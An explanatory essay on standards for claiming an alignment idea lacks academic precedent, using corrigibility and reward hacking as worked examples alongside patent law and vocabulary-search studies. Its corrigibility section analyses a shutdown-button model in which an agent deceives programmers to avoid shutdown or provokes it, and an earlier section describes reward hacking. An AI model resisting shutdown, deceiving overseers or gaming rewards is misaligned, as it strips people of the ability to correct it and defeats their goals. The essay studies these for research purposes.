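# Evidence standards for claiming that an alignment idea has no academic precedent

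## What a no-precedent claim says and how such claims are made

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act on the goals and values that people intend. Researchers in the field have introduced many coinages, which are new terms for ideas. "Corrigibility", for instance, means that an AI system does not resist when its operators correct it or switch it off. A "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

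Writers on alignment sometimes claim that the idea behind a new term has no counterpart in economics, law, philosophy or computer science. This is a no-precedent claim, meaning a claim that no earlier academic work contains the idea. A precedent here is earlier academic work that contains the idea, whatever name the work uses. (In law, a precedent is a past case that guides or binds later judges.) Because a no-precedent claim covers all earlier academic work, a single overlooked article can refute it.

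### Why alignment has so many new terms

In most academic fields, referees know the literature and object when a paper renames a standard idea, which pushes authors towards the existing vocabulary. Much early alignment work never went through such review. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces modern alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and notes that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject. Alignment researchers instead published on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences and journals. They said they already worked with everyone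 they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were busy with other things. Speed mattered too, since even the fastest conferences take about three months.

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) counted 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv, the server where computer scientists post papers before or instead of formal review. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The ratio probably overstates the forum's share, because the team noticed that its first collection had missed recent papers and trained a classifier to find more. A shorter version for the forum, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, describes the most conceptual part of the field as insular and as the work of comparatively few people. People doing conceptual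 work also have the greatest need to name things. Someone who does not know the economist's word for an idea must invent one, and readers from the same small circle are unlikely to point out the older word.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the community, describes online community-building, including forums, as one of four core sites where the field sustains itself and produces knowledge. The founders of the Alignment Journal wrote in 2026 that alignment research still had no canonical venue, and that deep expert review on the forums often went only to the most popular work. They plan to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's abstract that covers, among other things, the paper's relation to earlier work. The journal began to invite selected papers in September 2026. It does not require strict novelty and will accept works of translation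 and synthesis, so a paper showing that economists already had some alignment idea could in principle appear there.

### Crosswalks and their blank entries

A crosswalk is a document that pairs the terms of one field with their counterparts in another. Some crosswalks map alignment onto a single discipline. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract. The designer writes a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every state of the world, and the drafter writes terms that fix what the other party earns for what they do. Neither can cover everything. The paper pairs each reason that economists and lawyers give for gaps in contracts with a reason for flaws in reward functions. Drafters and designers both cannot think of every contingency. Drafters also leave out terms that no court could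 verify, much as designers leave out rewards that no known learning technique could implement. Contracting parties may plan to renegotiate, and designers may likewise plan to revise a reward once they have learned more.

They also note that the strategic reasons for leaving gaps in a contract carry over less easily to machines, because a human agent has their own interests and bargains over terms, whereas the designer sets the machine's goal. The rows of their table come from contract theory, so an alignment idea with no counterpart in that field would not appear. An idea's absence from the table is therefore no evidence about whether it has a precedent.

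Two later papers map alignment onto law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey three uses of law: legal rules for AI systems to obey, legal methods of interpretation to guide their reasoning, and legal concepts as a blueprint for trust and cooperation. They write that alignment has "generally overlooked" law. This describes what alignment researchers have drawn on but leaves open whether legal scholarship already contains a given alignment idea. The survey's list of problems that law and alignment share, such as delegation and the faithful application of principles to novel cases, suggests that legal scholarship contains several such ideas.

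Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges. A judge extrapolates from past cases and a model from its training data, and both need some further principle when the past supports more than one answer. After reviewing other legal scholarship on AI, much of it on particular doctrines such as copyright, Caputo calls the paper "the first the author can find" to argue from jurisprudence proper. Caputo also reports an April 2024 search of the legal database Westlaw for "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's name for a method of training a model against a written list of principles. It returned three results, all from one journal's symposium. Anyone can repeat this search, which is a merit, but the phrase was coined in alignment research, so the search could only find legal writers who had already borrowed it. It would miss, for example, a 1985 comparison of judges with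 machines, which would have used other words.

Other crosswalks pair each of many ideas with older work from any field. An early one is Luke Muehlhauser's *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (2012). The Sequences are a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on reasoning, philosophy and AI, with few citations. Muehlhauser, who then directed Yudkowsky's institute, wanted to connect them to the professional literature. He sorted the connections by how likely readers were to have missed them. The obvious ones involved the essays on evolution, quantum physics, probability and cognitive bias, which largely cover textbook material. The less obvious ones involved the essays on free will, whose conclusion he identified as standard compatibilism (the view that free will and determinism can both be true), and those on metaethics, which he compared with theories by the philosophers Jackson and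 Railton. The last group was work he thought Yudkowsky had not met when he wrote the essays, including a decision theory by Wolfgang Spohn that resembles Yudkowsky's own. For the essays on machine intelligence, he also separated the earlier writings that Yudkowsky cited from those Yudkowsky had probably read but not cited and those he had probably never seen, such as a 1966 work by Cade.

This is useful as a reading list but has gaps as a test of precedent. The headings record what readers and Yudkowsky knew, not how closely each pair matches, so a textbook that covers nearly all of an essay is listed the same way as a philosopher who shares one conclusion. Some of the works are also too late to be precedents. Muehlhauser pairs a 2007 essay on whether people are purely selfish with a 2011 book by Batson, and Yudkowsky objected in the comments that several of the citations postdated his essays.

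In the comments below the post, a reader asked Muehlhauser whether he had failed to find earlier academic work for any parts of the Sequences. He replied that he "didn't look very hard" and had listed only some of what he already knew. If an essay is missing from his list, he may have searched and found nothing, never searched, or known of a match and left it out. Because he says he searched little, an essay's absence is almost no evidence that it was original.

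A companion post from October 2012, *Original Research on Less Wrong*, indexes forum posts that its compiler judged to be significant original research. The compiler conceded "much fuzziness" about what counts as original and promised "subjective judgment calls". A commenter asked about the method, pointing out that the forum and academia use different jargon and that judging originality would require expertise in both. The worry is sound, because an index of this kind turns blank entries into positive claims of novelty, and readers can't check those claims from a short summary of each post.

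People who map terms between database vocabularies have a simple way to avoid the ambiguity. Mapping Commons' *Class: NoTermFound* defines a marker that mappers enter when they cannot find a counterpart for a term. Under the specification, they should also name the source that lacked the term. An alignment crosswalk could follow the same rule with little extra work. Its compiler would write "no counterpart found" with the name of the literature searched, and would leave an entry blank only where nobody had looked.

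### Four claims that people run together

"This idea has no precedent" has at least four meanings, so even a careful search can lead to the wrong claim. It may mean that no other field uses the word, that no other field has the concept, that nobody elsewhere has proved the corresponding formal result, or that there is no body of research on the question. Each meaning requires different evidence, as the term "reward hacking" shows. Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

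A text search can quickly show whether economists use the words "reward hacking", but that settles very little about precedent. Economists who wrote about a similar problem in the 1990s used the terms "multitasking" and "teaching to the test". This is a vocabulary mismatch, in which two groups use different words for the same thing, so a search for one group's terms misses the other group's work.

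To look for the concept, one has to define its parts and then read work that describes them in other words. Here, roughly, someone rewards an agent for something easy to measure, also cares about something that is not, and gets more of the first at the expense of the second. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to a 1991 paper by Holmstrom and Milgrom about teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who in 1994 described mechanics who are paid per completed repair and so mislead customers about which repairs they need. If those are the right parts, one such passage refutes the claim that economics lacks the concept. A critic might answer that the boat exploited a flaw in the scoring while the teacher merely shifted effort, and the disagreement would then be about how to define the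 concept.

Two fields can share a concept without sharing the theorems about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it may be better to weaken the rewards for a measurable task, because strong ones can draw effort away from a task that nobody can measure. Whether this also holds for a system that learns from rewards depends on the assumptions, so the evidence is a line-by-line comparison of what each model assumes about what the agent wants, how effort reduces its payoff, and what the other party can observe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson by analogy, suggesting, for example, that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed if its rewards for cooperative driving are unreliable. A result can also be new even when academics have already studied the concept. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that academics had already studied one kind of cooperation between programs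 under the name "program equilibrium", but that the forum's later results on "Löbian cooperation", which rest on a theorem of mathematical logic, were new "as far as anyone knows".

A body of research is a large amount of work sustained over time, and the evidence for one is surveys, textbooks, and papers that cite and correct each other. If a no-precedent claim means that no such body exists, a claim about misdirected incentives would be easy to refute, because economists and legal scholars have worked on incomplete contracts for several decades. In other cases, a single article may contain the concept although no research followed from it, or many people may have studied the question without reaching the answer that an alignment researcher now proposes.

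### What each error costs

A false claim of novelty leads people to repeat old work and to miss results they could have used. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. A designer who thought that reward hacking was unknown outside AI would miss the economists' advice about weakening the measurable reward. People also miss known objections. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post complained that LessWrong treated free will as a solved problem based on essays that restate compatibilism, without engaging any of the philosophers who argue against it.

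A false claim of precedent hides a real difference. Yudkowsky argued this at length in his reply to Muehlhauser. He wrote that philosophy is so varied that "you can often find a conclusion similar to anything", while most of the substance lies in the motivations, the arguments, the exact form of the conclusion and what one does with it. Others had held that one ought to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. He argued that holding this view without being able to formalise the reason is not the same as inventing his decision theory. He also feared that people who heard that the Sequences repeat academic work would see no need to read that work, and so would never learn that it was different.

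Muehlhauser answered, correctly, that he had hedged his entries with words like "mostly" and "much of". His post also credits the Sequences with much original content, but readers still began to tweet that the Sequences were mostly unoriginal. One commenter who had never read them wrote that the list made them much less likely to do so, and another had gone straight to Spohn's papers. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with false claims of precedent being harder to correct than false claims of novelty. Anyone who comes across the older paper can correct a false claim of novelty by citing it. Correcting a false claim of precedent requires reading both works closely enough to show where they differ, and the claim itself discourages people from doing that.

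## Deciding in advance what would count as a precedent

Someone who searches before deciding what counts as a match can reach either verdict. They can find a precedent for every idea by accepting any resemblance, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about comparisons with philosophy, or for none by requiring a match in every detail. The searcher often has a stake in the answer, too. People who hope their idea is new will find some difference in each candidate, and a critic who has just read the new paper may see its ideas in older papers that don't contain them.

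Patent examiners face the same temptation. The United States Patent and Trademark Office tells them, in its *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, to settle the scope of the invention before deciding what to search for and where. To guard against hindsight, it quotes a court's advice that the person deciding must "forget what he or she has been taught" about the invention and think back to the time when the inventor made it.

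A written standard helps people judge consistently. For *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of the researchers judged 51 research ideas against a definition they had fixed beforehand. They counted an idea as novel if it differed from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. They judged from those papers alone, because outside knowledge had influenced some verdicts in an earlier round. They disagreed on 8 of the 51 ideas, four times because one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper and only twice over whether a subtle contribution counted. Judges from outside the project would probably agree less often.

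However, agreement does not show that the standard is right. Under this definition, an idea is novel even if it only changes how one tests a known method. A stricter definition might have reversed some of the verdicts with just as much agreement, so anyone who claims an idea has no precedent has to state and defend the standard.

### Building an element chart

An element chart is a table that splits an idea into its necessary parts and marks which of them each candidate precedent contains. To make one, a researcher first restates the idea without coined terms, in words that a lawyer or economist of fifty years ago would have understood. The researcher then lists the parts and tests each by removing it. If the idea is still the same without a part, that part is a detail and should come off the list.

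If the list of features a precedent must have includes an artificial agent, no work about people can match, and the idea is new to most of law and economics by definition. Anyone who thinks that the machine makes a difference should say what the difference is and list that instead. For instance, programmers can rewrite a machine's goals, while an employer can only give an employee new orders.

Some kinds of overlap matter more than others. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system of AI research assistants, includes a test of whether software can find the earlier work that overlaps with a paper. The test gives full weight to a shared problem, method or mechanism, and a weight of 0.3 to shared data or a shared setting. With equal weights, two papers that only used the same dataset would look as close as two that proposed the same mechanism. The reasoning is sound, but the test treats the works each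 paper cites as the correct answers, so it can't show whether these weights help find precedents that an author missed.

It is also possible to remove too much. The USPTO warns examiners against reducing an invention to its "gist". In one of its examples, a district court focused on the concept of making smooth depressions in contact lenses with a laser, and disregarded the patent's express limits on the lens material and on the surface around the marks. The equivalent mistake with corrigibility is to reduce it to "people can switch it off", which is also true of any appliance with an off switch.

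### Corrigibility as a worked example

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the concept for AI systems that might one day be able to resist their programmers. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, since an agent that someone switches off, or gives a different goal, will achieve less of its present one. Without the coinage, their idea has four elements:

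1. The agent has goals of its own and enough ability to consider resisting.
2. It accepts correction or shutdown, including changes to its goals.
3. It has no incentive to prevent the intervention or to cause it.
4. It passes these properties on to any successors or helpers it creates.

This list condenses two longer ones in the paper, which sets out four requirements for corrigibility in general and five for the narrower problem of a shutdown button. The ban on manipulating or deceiving the programmers falls under the absence of an incentive, and the requirement that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal falls under having goals. The list omits the requirement that a corrigible agent tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. A chart should include any omitted requirements in a note so that a critic can add them back.

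The absence of an incentive is the hardest element to find elsewhere, and the paper uses a small model to define it precisely. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's payoff comes from its normal goal unless the button is pressed, in which case it receives a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down.

Suppose that the agent's ordinary first action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the chance of a press is 50%. The agent could instead deceive the programmers, which costs it one point but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. The expected payoffs are:

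- ordinary action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- deception: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

The agent does better by deceiving whenever *c* is below 7.75. Suppose the agent could also alarm the programmers on purpose, which again loses it one point but raises the chance of a press to 90%. That action is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, and it beats the ordinary action whenever *c* is above 10.25.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that if the payoff for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some of its payoff to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to cause the press. In this simple model, they can remove both incentives by setting *c* to the most the agent could get with the button unpressed, here 10, which makes the agent indifferent to the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, so this does not meet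 every requirement on the list. None of the proposals in the paper does.

They also reject the obvious alternative of penalising deception and resistance, because a penalised agent still gains by finding some form of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that wants to resist but cannot is therefore not corrigible in their sense. Most human institutions work by restraining people who have reasons to resist, so this part of the definition excludes many candidate precedents.

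Later writers have changed the list. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button and that do not try to prevent or cause the press. The paper's own version covers any request to shut down, but only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. An army officer who realises that he is unfit for command and asks his superiors to relieve him would break the 2015 rule against causing one's own shutdown but satisfy the 2026 version. Anyone making a no-precedent claim about "corrigibility" should therefore state whose definition they are using and what year it is from.

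### Grading the candidates

Each candidate receives one of four match grades:

- Full match: a single work contains every element, in the same relation to each other, in whatever words.
- Partial match: a single work describes an agent with the central property but lacks at least one element, or has it only in part.
- Same question only: the work addresses the problem that the idea is meant to solve, but answers it in another way or not at all.
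- Analogy only: the work concerns something else, and a reader has to supply the resemblance.

Distinguishing a full match from a shared question takes care when the idea is itself a question. Soares and colleagues described a property and found no design that has it. An earlier author who described the same property and also found no design would be a full match. Similarly, in patent law, the USPTO notes that an invention may lie in discovering the source of a problem, even if the remedy is obvious once the source is identified.

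Researchers who build software to assess novelty tend to use a single number instead. *NoveltyScope* (2026) scores ideas from 1, where all aspects already exist in earlier work, to 5, where the idea is absent from earlier work and may open new directions. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (2025) uses 0 for an identical or reworded idea, 0.5 for one that shares about half its content with an existing idea, and 1 for a distinct idea. These scores are convenient for ranking many papers, but they don't show which parts of an idea are missing from earlier work, which is what a reader most needs to know when judging a no-precedent claim.

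The chart below grades four kinds of candidate against the 2015 definition.

| Candidate | Goals of its own | Accepts correction or shutdown | No incentive to prevent or cause it | Passes it on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law: revocable authority | Yes | Yes, as a legal duty | No | Partly | Partial match |
| Political theory: civilian control of the military | Yes | Yes, as a professional norm | Partly | Partly | Partial match |
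| Political theory: constitutional entrenchment | Yes | No, the rule binds officials whether or not they accept it | No | The rule binds successors | Same question only |
| Engineering: emergency stops | No | Yes | Not applicable | No | Analogy only |

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. The owner, called the principal, can generally revoke the agent's authority at any time, even in breach of contract, and the agent must then stop. Agents can sometimes appoint subagents, who also owe duties to the principal, so the succession element is partly present. The incentive element is missing. An agent who will lose a commission has good reason to resist, and the law's remedy is liability, the kind of penalty that Soares and colleagues reject. Correction is also narrower, since a principal can change an agent's instructions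 but not the agent's preferences.

Agency law also has an exception to revocability. A lender may hold a power to sell the borrower's property on default, and the borrower cannot simply revoke it. Many lawyers would say that this isn't true agency, because the lender holds the power for the lender's own benefit. Either way, revocability is lost in a case where the holder has a strong interest of their own, which is the case corrigibility is about.

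Civilian control of the military comes closer. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a corrigible superintelligent agent as one that accepts constraints it could overcome. An army's obedience is similar, since it could often overthrow the government it serves. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that the best safeguard was a highly professional officer corps, which would serve any civilian government with legitimate authority. His proposal relies on shaping officers' values as well as deterring them, and military academies teach this professional ethic to each new generation.

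It is still only a partial match. An officer who believes in obedience may also want to keep his command, and the theory doesn't require him to be indifferent to losing it or to ensure that every organisation he sets up will obey in turn. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also contrasts a bounded, socially embedded advantage in capability with that of a superintelligent agent, which social enforcement might not reach. Whether this difference should affect the grade depends on the first element. An army qualifies if the idea requires only "enough ability to consider resisting". Someone who thinks that the agent must be far more capable than its overseers should write that into the chart before considering any armies.

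Constitutional entrenchment makes some provisions harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles. A provision that entrenches regular elections keeps future governments removable, so its drafters shared the worry that people in power will try to stay there. They responded with an external rule that relies on courts, voters and other officials to enforce it and leaves office-holders' incentives unchanged. Entrenchment also makes a provision hard for later generations to correct.

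Of the candidates in the chart, the emergency stop is the closest in everyday language but the weakest precedent. Safety engineers make the stop override a machine's other functions, and they often design the circuit so that a broken wire halts the machine. This handles faults well, but a lathe has no incentive to resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues make the same point, writing that it is straightforward to program simple agents to stop at the press of a button. The problem begins only when an agent is capable enough to think of disabling the button or deceiving the people near it.

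The chart can also help a searcher find other literature to check. Its incentive element describes a payment that leaves someone with no reason to resist removal and no reason to seek it. Companies promise some chief executives a large severance payment, or "golden parachute", if they lose their job in a takeover. Since the 1980s, economists have discussed whether these payments make executives less likely to fight a takeover, and whether an excessive payment would make them too eager to sell the company. These two concerns correspond to the two thresholds of the shutdown model. The literature on parachutes would rate a partial match, because it concerns one person's job and does not require the executive to make successors equally removable. Someone who started from the coined term would probably never find this literature, because it has little to do with the words "shutdown" or "correction".

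### What carries over from patent law

Patent examiners distinguish two ways in which older work can defeat an application. One is anticipation, which means that a single earlier document already describes the invention. The USPTO's *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* requires that document to disclose every element, explicitly or inherently, arranged as in the claim, and to enable a skilled person to make the invention without undue experimentation. BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 2131*, a patent firm's annotated copy of another part of the examiners' manual, adds that the elements must all come from that one document but that the terminology need not be identical.

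An invention can also fail because it would have been obvious. To show this, examiners may combine several documents, as long as they explain why a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found the whole invention obvious. The European Patent Office draws a related distinction in *Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)*. An X marks a document that on its own defeats a claim to novelty or to an inventive step, the European counterpart of non-obviousness, while a Y marks one that defeats the inventive step only in combination with others.

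Anticipation is a good model for a full match, because only a single work that contains the whole idea can refute a no-precedent claim. A critic could tick every box in the corrigibility chart by taking obedience from agency law, indifference from golden parachutes and succession from constitutional law, without finding anyone who had put the elements together. The chart's rows are also too broad to show whether a single work contains every element. "Agency law" covers thousands of works, so a finished chart would give each book or article its own row.

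According to the USPTO, a document can anticipate a broad claim by describing a single instance of it. That rule also applies here. If someone claims that no earlier work describes any agent with the four elements, one article about a single kind of official with all four would refute the claim. The more generally an author states an idea, the more earlier work can refute the claim that it has no precedent.

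Patent law's requirement that a document enable the reader to make the invention makes sense for a claim about a theorem or an algorithm, where a vague hint of the result is not a precedent. It would be unfair for a claim about a concept. For example, Soares and colleagues could not build a corrigible agent, so an earlier writer should not have to either.

Whether an idea was obvious is a separate question from whether it has a precedent. Showing that an idea combines two familiar ones does not refute the claim that nobody had combined them, though it may show that the step was small. The patent test for obviousness also fits alignment poorly, because it imagines a person of ordinary skill who knows all the relevant earlier work. When an idea combines decision theory with the law of agency, no real person may have known both, and combining them may have been hard for that reason. The test's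 demand for an explicit explanation is still worth keeping. Someone who calls an alignment idea an obvious combination should name the works and explain what would have led a reader of one to the other.

When judging whether an invention is obvious, patent examiners can use only "analogous art", which means documents that come from the inventor's field or are reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. The USPTO illustrates this with an application for a hair brush, which examiners rejected because of earlier patents on toothbrushes. The applicant objected that toothbrushes belonged to a different field. The court interpreted "hair brush" to include brushes for facial hair, and a toothbrush could be used to brush a moustache, so the earlier patents counted. The decision depended on the definition of one term, which is another reason to write definitions down before the search.

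Anticipation has no such limit, so a document from any field can count. In one well-known case, an applicant could not patent a conical top for dispensing popcorn because an older patent had described the same shape as a spout for oil cans. No-precedent claims should follow this rule, which means an alignment researcher cannot dismiss an article because it appeared in a journal of military history. The analogous-art test is still useful for planning a search, since to apply it the searcher has to ask who else has had this problem. The USPTO cautions that the answer often depends on how one perceives the problem, and that too narrow a view may limit what counts. For example, few older fields are pertinent to "how to switch off an AI", but many are pertinent if the problem is described as "how to keep a powerful subordinate removable".

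### Same name, different thing

An element chart is meant to prevent two mistakes, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the first with "orderliness", a label that covers both a questionnaire item about doing unexpected things and one about never being able to find anything. It illustrates the second with "grit" and "conscientiousness", which can both describe a person who agrees with "I finish whatever I begin".

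A jangle, a vocabulary mismatch that nobody has noticed, leads to a false claim of novelty. Critics have alleged one over "superposition", a term from research on the insides of neural networks. A jingle leads to a false claim of precedent. Philosophers have long called a belief "incorrigible" if nobody could show the believer to be mistaken, as may be true of the belief that one is in pain. A keyword search for "corrigibility" will find this literature, which is unrelated to switching off AI systems.

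Jingles also arise within AI research. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines corrigibility as an agent's amenability to correction, modification or shutdown by authorised humans. It mentions the incentives that make this hard to guarantee, but its definition does not require their absence or mention successors. Under that definition, agency law and civilian control would be close to full matches. Two people using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether corrigibility has a precedent and both be right.

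According to *Beyond redundancy* (2026), current worries about the growing number of psychological concepts focus mainly on jangles, partly because standard statistical tools can detect redundancy. Jingles get less attention, and a reviewer who looks only for redundancy may mistake a real difference for duplication. Critics of alignment's vocabulary run the same risk if they look only for old ideas under new names.

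In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) tried to count both fallacies in a public collection of personality tests. The collection contains 4,452 questionnaire items grouped into 459 scales, each with a label such as "friendliness" for what it is supposed to measure. Wulff and Mata used a language model to turn every item and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They averaged the embeddings of each scale's items to represent its content. They could then compare how similar two scales were in content with how similar their labels were.

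To count fallacies, they needed cut-offs for "similar" and "different". They assumed that the collection measures between 5 and 100 distinct traits. With five equally common traits, about 80% of all pairs would concern different traits, so they treated the least similar 80% of pairs as different. With 100, about 1% of pairs would concern the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same. A jingle was a pair with matching labels but different content, and a jangle was a pair with different labels but matching content. They found 504 candidates, 340 jingles and 164 jangles.

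These totals depend on cut-offs that Wulff and Mata call arbitrary, though they report that the proportion of jingles to jangles stayed similar under other choices. Only 5.9% of the jingles involved the same trait name in two tests. The rest involved near-synonyms such as "friendliness" and "amiability", where one scale asked about bad moods and the other about warming to people quickly. Many jangles arose because the two scales shared some of their questions. For example, a "conscientiousness" scale and an "organization" scale had seven items in common. In seven of the jangles, the scales shared no items, and those are the nearest thing in the data to two fields describing one idea in different words.

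The embeddings were informative but far from exact. On data not used in training, the model's predictions of how strongly two scales would correlate had a correlation of 0.63 with the real figures. The comparison also ignored direction, so a scale and its opposite could count as close. This would be a serious weakness in a search for precedents, because a treatise on making an institution impossible to change shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on keeping an agent changeable. Wulff and Mata also point out that concepts with similar meanings are not necessarily the same. Feeling stressed and having raised levels of the hormone cortisol are related, but theorists may need to distinguish them.

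Their attempt to repair the labels shows that the two fallacies trade off. Putting many scales under one label removes jangles but creates jingles, and splitting labels does the opposite. Their scheme with the fewest labels used 68 instead of 277 and left 228 fallacies, 215 of them jingles. They report a 58% reduction, measured from 540 fallacies rather than the 504 they had counted earlier. The scheme with the fewest fallacies used 150 labels and still left 154. Anyone who sets a standard for precedents faces the same trade-off. With a looser standard, they will catch more old ideas under new names but also mistake more different ideas for the same one.

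## Searching by keyword when disciplines use different words

When an idea's name was coined recently, searching for that name provides almost no evidence about whether the idea is new. Alignment researchers introduced "mesa-optimizer" in 2019, so a search for it will find no work from before 2019, whether or not someone had the idea earlier.

Searching for the newly coined term is useful only because a later author may have connected it to older work, for instance by writing that economists call reward hacking a multitasking problem. One sentence like that supplies the older term and can save weeks. So it makes sense to search for the new term first and read the results for older vocabulary, but an empty result should not count as evidence that the idea is new.

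To find earlier work directly, a searcher has to guess which words it uses. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how good people are at guessing them.

### How often two people choose the same word

Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. In many common situations, a simulated computer system that recognised only one designer's favourite word for each item failed 80 to 90% of the time.

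The same four researchers had described the experiments and their four sets of data at length in The Bell System Technical Journal (1983). Secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for correcting a marked-up text. University students described common objects, homemakers sorted items from a swap-and-sale list into categories, and cooks chose index words for recipes. The chance that two people used the same word ranged from 0.07 for the basic editing operations to 0.18 for the recipes. Even the same student, given the same kind of correction twice, used the same verb only 34% of the time.

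When expert cooks chose index words for other experts, their words matched 11% of the time, compared with 32% when novices chose words for novices. With only eight cooks at each skill level, the gap may be partly chance, but there is no evidence here that experts choose words other people will try. The researchers also say that people greatly overrate how obvious their own choices are, because each person thinks of only one or a few of the possible names.

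Scholars in one discipline learn a shared vocabulary, so they probably agree on what to call a theory more often than these volunteers agreed on what to call a recipe. Scholars in different disciplines lack that shared training. Even professional searchers differ widely in the terms they choose. Bates (1996), in *Human, Database, and Domain Factors in Content Indexing and Access*, cites a study by Saracevic and Kantor that compared the queries of pairs of experienced searchers working on the same question. Across 800 comparisons, the two queries were identical 1.5% of the time and had at most a quarter of their terms in common 56% of the time.

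### Why twenty synonyms are worth less than they seem

Furnas and colleagues proposed "unlimited aliasing", in which a system accepts every word that people use for a thing. They calculated that this could increase the success rate several-fold. Someone searching a library they did not build can do the equivalent by trying many words for the same thing.

A simple formula shows how much this might help. Suppose that each alias has a chance *p* of matching the word in a relevant document, and that the aliases succeed or fail independently. One alias fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

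1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.07, a search succeeds 30% of the time with five aliases and 77% with twenty. With *p* at 0.18, the figures are 63% and 98%. Twenty aliases seem to be enough for most purposes.

Real synonyms find fewer documents than the formula predicts, because they tend to miss the same ones. Someone who thinks of "reward hacking" will also think of "reward gaming" and "gaming the reward", but all three will miss a paper about teaching to the test. Suppose *p* averages 0.12, but half of the relevant documents use words the searcher could have guessed (*p* = 0.24) and half use words the searcher doesn't know (*p* = 0). The formula, applied to the average, predicts that twenty aliases will find 92% of the documents. They will find just under 50%, and a hundred more aliases of the same kind would hardly change that.

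The naming experiments show a similar shortfall. For the common objects, *p* was 0.12, so the formula predicts that fifteen names per object would cover 85% of the words people use. The Bell researchers estimated that fifteen names covered only 60 to 80%. A few words were very popular, but more than 340 appeared only once, and no list of likely synonyms will include most of those. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports a similar figure from the 1987 paper, about 80% coverage with as many as twenty synonyms for a command.

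The Bell researchers point out that it is more reasonable to assume words are independent when different people propose them. A searcher should therefore ask an economist, a lawyer and a psychologist to describe the idea before any of them sees the others' terms.

Each added word also brings in documents that use it in another sense. Brennan notes that in a system with only 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command by it just 15% of the time. In a 1993 experiment, Brooks found no evidence in favour of unlimited aliasing and concluded that some index terms are better than others. A term from a vocabulary the search has not yet covered is more useful than another variant of a term already on the list.

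### A legal team that found a fifth of its documents

The best-known test of keyword searching on a large collection comes from a lawsuit. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied a company's defense lawyers, who used an IBM system called STAIRS to search the full text of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for any combination of words. A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case, but *Text retrieval* (Bauman, 1994) later identified it as the litigation over the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, whose automatic trains had failed in various ways.

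The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries. A lawyer judged each batch of documents and could ask for any number of further searches. The searching ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found what was needed, which the lawyers had stipulated was at least 75% of the relevant documents.

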